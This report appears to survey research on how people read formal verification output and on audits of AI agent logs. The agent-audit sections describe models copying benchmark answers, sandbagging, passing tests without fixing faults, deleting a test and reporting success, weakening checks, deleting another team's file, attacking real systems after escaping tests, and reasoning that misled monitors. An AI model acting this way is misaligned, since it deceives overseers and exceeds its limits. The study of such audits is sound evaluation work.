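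### Examples of what a rule forbids

Model finders normally show only situations a specification allows. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to also show forbidden situations, labelled as such. They recruited 848 people online and later excluded those who weren't taking the task seriously.

Participants saw pictures instead of the specification. The pictures showed, for instance, imaginary "blobs" that ate and sang according to four hidden rules, such as "exactly two blobs are eating" and "a blob sings to at most one other". Some people saw 12 permitted scenes, while others saw eight permitted scenes and four forbidden ones that each broke exactly one rule. Everyone then sorted eight new scenes into permitted and forbidden, and picked the four real rules from a list of eight.

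Groups that saw forbidden scenes generally sorted new scenes better. Showing several permitted scenes side by side had no clear effect. Across the seven displays, the differences in sorting were statistically significant for two sets of rules but not for a third, more complex set about a spaceship's route. The display made no significant difference to how well participants picked out the rules in any of the three sets. Forbidden examples may therefore help people recognise violations without helping them say what the rule is. That could be enough for an operator who has to stop a bad refund, but not for an auditor who has to approve the wording of the rule.

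Seven students thought aloud as they worked with the forbidden scenes. They guessed which rule a scene broke, then checked whether all the permitted scenes obeyed it. With a larger specification, about the residents of a small town, there were too many possible rules to guess. Pairs of scenes that differed in only one way helped there, because the difference suggested what to look for. For the refund rule, a good pair would be Ben's refund at 09:12 with no earlier check and an identical refund with a check at 09:05.

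### Choosing a rule by judging cases

If people judge cases better than formulas, it makes sense to let them choose a rule by judging short traces, as Mendoza and colleagues do. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. A language model proposes candidate formulas for an English sentence, and the system compares them two at a time. If the person's answers eliminate every candidate, the system reports a problem.

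One of their sentences is "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first." A candidate formula gets this wrong by requiring the light to be on at the start and, from some later point, off for good. Another candidate is correct. Two short sequences separate them:

| Sequence | Wrong formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Off, on, then off forever | Rejects | Accepts |
| On, on, then off forever | Accepts | Rejects |

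Anyone who understands the sentence can see that the first sequence fits and the second doesn't.

The researchers tried the system on people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic. The candidate formulas were answers that people had given in the earlier studies of misconceptions, so the wrong ones were real mistakes. The median participant classified 13 sequences when there were nine candidates, 10 when there were seven, and eight when there were three. If each answer had ruled out half of the remaining candidates, four sequences would have been enough for nine candidates, but 13 yes-or-no questions are not much work for a rule that a company may use for years.

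These medians measure effort, not whether people reached the right formula. Such a system has to tolerate some wrong answers, because someone who answers correctly 95% of the time has only about a 51% chance of getting 13 in a row right. The person also has to know what the rule is for. A manager who isn't sure whether a telephone check counts will give unreliable answers even if the examples are clear.

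### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 41 engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, who are much closer to the people who use verification results at work. Most found formal notation hard to understand and inconsistent specifications hard to identify. They were still interested in formal methods, which they thought could reduce manual work and make systems safer.

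Thirteen engineers who already knew formal methods then took part in an experiment with a tool the researchers had designed. The tool explains why a system's components together fail to meet the requirement for the whole system. It shows the model checker's usual formula and list of states, adds a statement naming the component and requirement at fault, and highlights the states and variables that matter.

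The engineers answered questions about the model checker's ordinary output and about the explained version. Most said the explanation helped them understand better and more quickly. The researchers had published their plan in advance and kept to it, so they didn't choose their questions after seeing the answers.

But the study had no control group, so the improvement could come partly from practice, or from politeness towards colleagues who had built the tool. The before-and-after questions also asked for opinions about understanding, speed, confidence and value. A stronger test would give half the engineers the ordinary output and half the explanation, and count how many in each group find a planted fault.

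People's opinions can be a poor guide to their accuracy. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment preferred specifications in words, and several said that words made the symbols' meaning clearer, but they judged those specifications no more accurately. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of research on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even where explanations had increased their trust and sense of understanding. A vendor's survey showing that users are satisfied would therefore be weak evidence that they could spot a bad rule.

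Feedback can reduce frustration without improving accuracy. In the path-drawing experiment, 14 people described confusion or frustration. Eight of them had drawn paths without feedback and only one had received feedback, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. Reducing frustration is still useful, because people who give up don't check anything.

### Students, engineers and auditors

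Researchers rely on students partly because specialists are hard to recruit. Danas and colleagues handed out well over a hundred short surveys at a conference of the experts they wanted to reach and received two replies.

Students in a logic course have usually practiced with formulas more recently than auditors have, so auditors who read formulas would probably make more errors than the students did. The public volunteers in the two game experiments may better represent readers without training, but they had only a short introduction to the notation, and a company could train its staff for longer.

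Auditors know their subject, whereas the experiments deliberately excluded subject knowledge by using blobs and capture-the-flag. That knowledge could help auditors or mislead them. A compliance officer would probably see at once that a check 18 minutes after a refund is useless. But Danas found that online workers who recognised the words in a specification sometimes jumped to conclusions without taking in its meaning, especially in simple tasks. Siu and colleagues report that in earlier research on Z, even trained readers fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to familiar things. Someone reading a formula about "refund" and "check" may likewise assume that it expresses the rule any sensible shop would want.

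The incentives were different too. Siu and colleagues paid participants $5 plus about 67 cents per correct answer, with a bonus for the best score. Participants did not risk losing a job or facing a regulator if they approved a faulty rule. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but extra time alone did little to improve accuracy in the path-drawing experiment.

None of these experiments asked people to read a Lean theorem or an explanation written by a language model, and none compared how much people trust a result with and without the word "verified". We can't assume that the error rates for short temporal formulas apply to those cases. A fluent explanation might remove the difficulty with symbols, but readers might still look only for reasons to agree.

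A company can measure how well its own staff understand specifications. It could give ten compliance officers ten rules each, with a fault planted in five of the rules, and show half the officers the formulas and the other half a few cases that each rule allows and forbids. It should count missed faults separately from false alarms.

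## What log audits of AI agents have found

Nobody plants the faults in a real log, so the auditor doesn't know how many there are. Most published audits cover agents being tested, because testers can share those logs without exposing customer data. Some of these audits traced low scores to flaws in the benchmark, and others found that an agent had scored well by copying the answers.

### Twenty-five faulty tasks in an airline benchmark

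Kirgis and colleagues compared model judges with people on τ-Bench Airline, a 50-task benchmark from the company Sierra. A language model plays an airline customer, and the agent has to talk with it, look up and change bookings, and follow a written policy. The researchers ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, a model got 20.8% of the tasks right five times out of five. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of five successes in a row.

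To find suspect tasks, the researchers looked for those with a success rate below 5% across all the agents, and for those that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. Language models then read the logs alongside the answer key, without seeing the grade, and judged whether the agent should have passed. The researchers then checked each task by hand. The 25 that they judged faulty fall into three groups:

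| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The upgrade tool changes the price but not the cabin |

In the first group, an agent that obeyed the policy failed the task, which may be one reason why better agents sometimes did worse.

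Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average rose to 40.0%. Those tasks were half of the total, so the average on them must have been about 1.6%. The evidence that they were faulty is the manual check and its broad agreement with the Amazon team's separate review. The increase itself isn't evidence, because removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always fail would have roughly doubled the score.

The logs also showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had about the same benchmark score. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A judge model looked for runs in which the agent faced this pressure and then gave an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo did this roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks are too few to measure the ratio precisely, and real customers may push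 harder than simulated ones, but an airline choosing between the two models would still want to know about the difference.

### Other scores that misled

Kirgis and colleagues also read hundreds of logs from other benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from evaluation organisations. They group the problems by the conclusion that someone might wrongly draw from a score:

| Wrong conclusion | What the logs or a closer review showed |
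|---|---|
| The agent has the skill | Coding agents found the fix in the project's own version history |
| The agent lacks the skill | The model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty |
| The skill will be useful at work | Project maintainers would reject about half the software fixes that passed the tests |
| The agent is safe to use | Nearly 40% of web agents' successful tasks in one test involved a policy violation |

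A 2025 log review by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on many benchmarks with shared software, found that some web research agents had located the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. The agents noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for AI systems and copied the answers. Another agent had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but read the result from text files instead. The review also found agents that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount, which a pass-or-fail score counts the same as a harmless mistake.

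Missing software can make an agent's benchmark score too low. Transluce used Docent, its log-analysis tool, on runs of a cybersecurity benchmark called InterCode and found that agents kept trying to use packages that weren't installed. After the researchers installed them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%.

The rerun matters because a log alone can't show what caused a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors account for over half of failed tasks, but an agent that has already made a mistake may also make more tool errors, so fixing the tools might not make those runs succeed. They recommend comparing how common a behaviour is in successful and failed runs, then adjusting for differences between models and tasks, and not calling the behaviour a cause without an experiment.

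### Cheating on tests

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. A language-model scanner flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case:

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
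| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software faults | Read a later version of the code, with the fix in it | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Made the tests pass without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Produced the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | At least five models |

In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially formatted request. It instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

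Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Scores don't show these guesses, because a wrong guess counts the same as an honest failure.

Some of this behaviour broke rules that the agents had not been given. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the original instructions didn't forbid searching for Cybench walkthroughs or require agents to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. CAISI has since added both rules. The clearer instructions also reduced the scanner's false alarms, presumably because they specified what counted as cheating.

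Later audits report much higher rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when the instructions didn't warn against it. He compares this with CAISI's 0.3% of Cybench logs and another study's 3.4% of successful runs. CAISI's figure is a share of logs, while the other two are shares of successful runs. In Kouremetis's data, 41.5% of runs succeeded, so successful runs with cheating were about 15% of all runs. The studies also tested different models, so the figures can't be used to tell whether cheating has become more common.

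Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest wording, his measure of how readily they cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, though this may be chance, since the study's 1,518 runs work out to one run for each combination of model, task and wording.

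The UK's AI Security Institute counted models' attempts to cheat on its tests, whether or not they worked. It defined cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking the test's rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked afterwards, so asking them is not a reliable check. The institute's staff therefore read runs by hand before it publishes capability results.

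The security company Gray Swan published the newest comparison of agents' cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

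| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Faisal quotes a 95% range, or a similar margin, of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Whether a run counts as the third kind of cheating also depends on how the rubric defines it. If Gray Swan counted only tampering with the scorer, the agent that deleted the file would have no cheating on its record. A company that uses the ranking to choose a model should find out who or what labelled the runs, and how often those labels agree with a careful reader's.

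### What the transcripts showed in real break-ins

Between January and July 2026, Claude models being tested broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. The company published a first report in July and a fuller assessment in September, which reversed part of the first.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence, to see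 whether the models would act differently.

Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When it found signs that they were real, it sometimes wrote that its next step would work either way. Stronger signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool results one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic therefore thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

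The transcripts of two other models showed different reasoning. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack at once. That transcript looks reassuring, but in most reruns the model carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

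The same reasoning can mislead a scanner that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's text led them to treat everything as simulated. An auditor could guard against this by having one scanner read only the actions and tool results.

Finding the incidents was also difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which the agents also had internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, using a simple first stage to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

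Outside investigators face similar limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool a benchmark's scorer. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. METR (2026) investigated the attack and had over a thousand very long transcripts. It delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR's data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and OpenAI redacted some quantitative details.

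*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. This proportion may not hold for all such incidents, because the catalogue includes only cases that someone noticed and made public, and successful deception makes a case harder to notice.

### Ordinary use

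An auditor needs ordinary logs as well as incident reports to estimate how often agents misbehave in normal work. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A model judge looked for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens checks on its work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

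The judge marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. The rates of severe cases were:

| Source of sessions | Overselling | Monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The same rubric gave a rate of misleading behavior of about 2% for SWE-chat's logs and almost zero for Transluce's. The two groups may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents differently, and Zhang warns that the results can't rank models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Only Transluce's logs would let a company truthfully report that its agents almost never mislead anyone. Whoever holds the logs decides which ones outsiders see, so anyone who publishes a rate should explain how they chose the sessions.

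Conversations with chatbots are harder to study because they are private. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations without personal details and group similar summaries. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations, and the system withholds groups that are too small. Clio can show what people use a chatbot for, or that many accounts are making the same suspicious request, but it is less suitable for checking individual actions. Ben's unchecked refund would probably be indistinguishable from the others in a large group labelled "refund requests".

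### Would better benchmarks make log audits unnecessary?

Many of the problems these audits found were faults in the tests. A correct answer key would have fixed nine of the airline tasks, and blocking the internet would have stopped agents from looking up solutions. Designing benchmarks properly may therefore seem a better use of the money.

Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. CAISI's experience supports them. It now runs coding tests offline and limits security tests to approved sites, but it learned which loopholes to close by reading logs, and it still recommends reading them whenever a new model arrives. Stored logs can also help correct old results. After someone discovered that coding agents could find fixes in SWE-bench's version history, outsiders used the published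 logs to work out how much this had affected the leaderboard.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, so that a program can detect automatically when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on a model judge and is probably the better way to compare how readily models cheat. But the program detects only the planted shortcuts, so a person or a scanner still has to find any others in the log.

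### Do only outcomes matter?

The other objection is that a success should count even if the agent reached it by an unexpected shortcut. Finding the shortcut shows a useful ability, and a customer may not care how the agent got the result. Separate tests could check for dangerous behaviour.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copied an answer from the internet will fail on a new problem whose answer isn't there, so its score predicts little. They add that an agent may consider deceiving its evaluators and then answer honestly, which produces the same outcome as if it had never considered deception. This second example is weaker because Anthropic's reruns show that a model's written reasoning can be unreliable evidence of what it will do.

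The objection has some merit when only the measured outcome matters. If a company wants to know whether an attacker could take its server offline, GPT-4o's flood of random data is a valid answer, even though it doesn't show that the model can exploit a particular vulnerability. But many rules govern how an agent reaches a result. The shop's customers receive their money whether or not the agent checks their identity first, so a test of the payments alone would pass all three refunds.

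## How verification results are presented in products and certification

Companies already sell formal checks to customers who never see a formula, while certification bodies expect their assessors to read definitions and assumptions closely. In both cases, someone has decided which parts of the result the reader must check and which she can leave to specialists.

### An access policy at Amazon

Suppose the shop keeps its refund records in Amazon's cloud, under account 111. An access policy controls who can read them. In simplified form, it has three lines:

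```
ALLOW  account 222  to read refunds/*
ALLOW  anyone       to read refunds/*   if the request comes through network N
DENY   everyone     to read refunds/cards/*
```

A manager wants to know whether anyone outside the company can read the records. She tells Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer which accounts she trusts, here only 111, and doesn't have to write a specification. The engine behind the tool, Zelkova, turns the policy into a formula about every possible request, a method that John Backes and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). A request succeeds if at least one ALLOW line matches it and no DENY line does, so the question for the solver is roughly:

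```
allowed(r) = (account(r) = 222 OR network(r) = N)
             AND path(r) starts with "refunds/"
             AND NOT path(r) starts with "refunds/cards/"

Is there a request r with allowed(r) AND account(r) ≠ 111?
```

The solver returns "yes" and can give an example, such as account 222 reading `refunds/march`. A "no" would have covered every possible request, which testing could never do. But a single example isn't much help to the manager, because once she has dealt with it, the solver could produce another.

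Access Analyzer therefore groups requests into findings, using a method that Backes and colleagues explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020). The program uses the accounts and networks that appear in the policy to build descriptions of requests, from broad to narrow. For each description, it checks whether the policy allows a request that no narrower description covers.

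| Description | Is there such a request from outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, from anywhere | No | No finding |
| Anyone, through network N | Yes, for example account 333 | Finding |
| Account 222, from anywhere | Yes, through some other network | Finding |
| Account 222, through network N | Yes, but both findings above cover it | No finding |

The manager sees two findings, which together cover all the outside access that the policy allows. For each one, she decides whether the shop meant to grant the access. If so, she archives the finding. If not, she changes the policy, and the tool marks the finding as resolved when it analyses the policy again.

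The manager can answer "Did you mean to let account 222 read these records?" much more easily than a question about a formula. Amazon can also have specialists check the translation of its policy language once for all customers, whereas the shop's refund rule needs its own translation. The manager still has to choose the trusted accounts correctly. If she trusts every account in a group of companies, access by a sister company won't produce a finding. A finding shows only what the policy permits, so she would need a log to learn whether account 222 ever read anything.

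*A Billion SMT Queries a Day* is a 2022 paper about Zelkova by Neha Rungta of Amazon. Vendors report usage figures like the one in its title more often than they report how well users understand the results. A billion queries a day shows that the method is fast and reliable enough for everyday use, but it doesn't measure how often a manager archives a finding that she should have fixed.

### Rules extracted from a document

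Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, apply a similar method to a chatbot's answers. Each customer supplies its own rules, so the translation problem arises again. The customer uploads a document, such as a returns policy, and a language model extracts variables and logical rules from it. The customer's staff then review the rules, ideally with someone who knows the subject.

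Suppose the shop's document allows returns within 30 days if the item is unopened. When a customer asks a question and the chatbot replies, language models translate the exchange into premises (what the customer has said) and claims (what the chatbot has answered). A solver compares these with the rules and returns one of seven results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The premises and rules prove the claim | "Unopened, 10 days old": "You can return it" |
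| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | "Unopened, 40 days old": "You can return it" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on other facts | "10 days old": "You can return it" |
| Impossible | The premises or rules contradict one another | "Unopened, but I opened it yesterday" |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "I've had it about a month" |
| No translations | Nothing relevant matched the variables | A question about parking |
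| Too complex | The analysis exceeded its limits | A very long answer with many conditions |

"Satisfiable" is probably the easiest result to misread, because it sounds like approval in everyday English. In the example, the chatbot should have asked whether the item was unopened. "Impossible" needs its own category because in logic anything follows from a contradiction. Without that category, any answer to a self-contradictory question could be labeled "valid".

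The system can make mistakes when it translates the document into rules. If it misses "unopened", the solver will approve returns of opened items because it is correctly applying the wrong rule. Reviewers can check the extracted rules for such mistakes, but the experiments on temporal logic give little reason to expect that they will find every one. Amazon also lets reviewers save test questions with expected answers, and generates scenarios for them to accept or reject. These tasks are closer to judging single cases, which people do better.

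The other translation happens with every answer. If the rules contain both "days since purchase" and "days since delivery", a model may choose the wrong one. Amazon has several models translate the text and lets the customer set how much the models must agree. This catches inconsistent readings, but not mistakes the models share. Part of an answer may also have no matching variable. If the chatbot adds "and we'll send you a £20 voucher", the result can be "valid" for the return while the voucher goes unchecked. The system lists the untranslated parts, and the shop's software should show them next to the verdict.

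Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness above 99% for a method of this kind in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), meaning the method very rarely approved an answer that didn't follow from the rules. The figure doesn't measure whether a compliance officer would notice that "unopened" is missing.

### Messages for programmers with different levels of skill

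SPARK is a version of the programming language Ada with a tool that tries to prove that a program can't fail in certain ways and does what its author specified. The people who read the tool's messages can at least read code. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (Moy, 2021) describes how SPARK's developers at the company AdaCore adapted these messages to users' expertise.

His example is a short procedure that replaces every character in a text with a blank. The programmer numbers the characters from 1. The tool warns that an array index check might fail, gives the reason for the check, and shows a case where the text's numbering starts at 2 and the program tries to write to position 1. A beginner may not know that the numbering of text in Ada can start at a number other than 1, so these two values are more useful to her than the failed formula.

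Once the programmer has fixed this, she adds a requirement that all the characters be blank at the end. The program meets the requirement, but the tool can't prove it. It works backwards through the code, finds a loop that changes the text, and suggests adding a loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass. The tool can also report its internal decisions, such as why it didn't expand the loop into separate steps. That information confused beginners, so users now have to ask for it.

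In a few cases the tool suggests a correction to the specification itself. One common mistake is to put an "if" inside "for some". Suppose the shop wants to specify that it made some refund over £100 with a supervisor's approval, and writes:

`for some refund: if it is over 100, a supervisor approved it`

One refund of £40 makes this true, because the "if" part is false for that refund. The tool warns about the pattern and suggests two alternatives, one with "for all" and one with "and". It can also look for contradictory specifications by trying to prove "false" from them, but it does so only on request because the check takes extra time.

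Experts can open the proof and read the formulas inside it. Moy admits that this takes expertise which people acquire only with time.

The reader's main job is to decide whether a warning reflects a fault in the program or a missing fact in the proof. Counterexamples can mislead her because the prover reasons about a loop using only its invariant, so it may propose values that the real program could never produce. It also has trouble with some kinds of arithmetic. After several person-years of work on counterexamples, Moy still found much to improve. By 2021, SPARK showed counterexamples by default only at higher levels of proof effort, and the developers were working on replaying each one to check whether it could really happen.

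Moy attributes much of the difficulty to engineers thinking through a program step by step, as they would in a debugger, whereas the prover works from the conditions written about each part. His evidence is AdaCore's experience with its users, which is valuable, but he didn't test how many of them interpret a message correctly.

### What buyers and assessors have to check

A buyer of verified software usually sees only a finished proof, or a claim that one exists. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), publish a list of what their proof assumes. They assume, among other things, that the hardware works as specified, that the start-up code and some low-level code outside the proof are correct, and that devices that can write directly to memory work correctly. A faulty network card with this access could overwrite the kernel's data even if every proved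 line of the kernel is correct.

The buyer's engineers can go through the list of assumptions and check whether their own device satisfies each one. They also need to check that the proof covers their processor and settings, since the seL4 team has verified only some configurations. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 programme document, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is evidence about the assumptions as well as the proof, because an attacker can target either.

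In security certification, an independent evaluator also reviews the verification results. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, and its two highest levels require a formal model of the product's security policy. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, worked with the research institute Inria on *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations*, which sets rules for developers who submit proofs in Coq (now Rocq). Developers must finish every proof, list and justify every axiom, and let the evaluator rerun the proofs with a separate checker.

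The machine then checks the proof steps, so the evaluator can spend her time on definitions, theorem statements and axioms. The evaluation procedure makes her responsible for checking that the formal statements match the product, so she also has to compare the formal model with the ordinary documents that describe it. If the model of a smart card leaves out the command that resets its PIN, no proof about the model will cover that command.

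In aviation, DO-333 (2011) supplements DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and explains when a formal analysis can replace some of the usual tests. The applicant must show that the notation has an exact meaning, that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and that every assumption is justified. The assessor checks those arguments.

When engineers run tests, they measure which parts of the code the tests exercise, and a part they miss may turn out to be a function that nobody asked for. A proof that the software meets its requirements won't necessarily reveal such a function. DO-333 therefore also requires applicants who replace those tests with proofs to provide other evidence that the requirements are complete and the code does nothing unintended. They must still run some tests on the actual hardware.

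These documents are good guides to what an assessor should look for. They aren't evidence that assessors find it.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Using code review and testing, they found 16 bugs:

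| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The unverified layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. In one system, the unverified code packed messages incorrectly, so text inside a client's request could act as an extra command. The proofs covered the protocols, the hardest part of such systems to get right, and the researchers found no mistakes there. But someone who took "verified" to describe the whole system would have been wrong.

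Sixteen bugs in three research systems don't show how often commercial products fail, but recent cases follow the same pattern. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, an encryption library with formally verified parts, gave wrong results on some ARM processors. The cause was a hand-written substitute for a processor instruction, in a layer that the proofs assumed was correct. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi discussed this and other bugs and argued that calling such libraries verified can give users false assurance.

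In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. He used a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of damaged inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs depend on, and a way to crash the library through a part that had no proofs.

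A list of assumptions could have directed testers to most of these places. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on testing the boundary instead of retesting the proved core.

AI is also making proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Because these proofs are about compiled code, they don't have to assume that the compiler is correct, as many proofs do. But a library with all the proved security properties can still calculate the wrong answer, so each library needs a clear statement of what was proved.

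### The Safeguarded AI interfaces

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to pay for better ways of reading such results. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use a mathematical model of, say, a power grid to check that an AI agent's actions were safe. In February 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited teams to build the programme's software backend and its human-computer interfaces, with £14.2 million for both. The interface work was to last 30 months, with a decision after 12 on whether to continue. The call listed six uses:

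- drawing out specifications from people with different interests;
- writing models and specifications together with AI assistants;
- helping experts in a field audit and edit scientific models;
- revising a model or specification after a counterexample;
- reviewing proved guarantees alongside sample runs;
- watching live data for signs that the model no longer fits.

The list covers most of what a non-specialist needs to do with a formal result, but the measure of success is weaker. ARIA would judge the interfaces by how the programme's other funded teams rate their relevance, usefulness and performance. Many of those teams are mathematicians and computer scientists, so a good review from them wouldn't show that a grid operator could find a wrong assumption.

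In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the end of the programme's planned machine-learning strand, because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities it was meant to develop. Ammann, who became programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. It moved the strand's £18 million to tools and made cybersecurity the first area of application. The programme also gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers, which now looked unlikely.

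The programme kept the interface work and made it a more important part of the plan. Ammann argues that as AI agents produce more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. The new aims include tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

HASH, a software company, leads this part of the programme. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer explain that a process that looks like ten steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches, and that users need different amounts of detail. They also found that colleagues could use "model" or "specification" for some time before noticing that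 they meant different things by the word.

The published tools are at different stages of development. HASH's *Brunch* (2026) helps a user turn a rough idea into a specification, but its developers call it immature and recommend it only for experiments. *Safeguarded AI*, the SafeguardedAI programme's code collection, lists designs for eliciting specifications as in progress. Petrinaut is further along. It is a browser-based editor for Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between circles to show how a process changes. HASH offers a public demo that builds a Petri net from a plain-language description.

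In a September post, ARIA (2026) used Petrinaut to model a supplier whose only tanker delivers nitrogen to two customers. One customer reorders when 16 units remain, enough for about 17 hours. If the tanker has just left for the other customer, it may need nine hours to get there, four to return and six to reach the first customer. That is 19 hours in all, so the first customer's tank can run dry. A manager can follow this in the diagram without knowing the mathematics.

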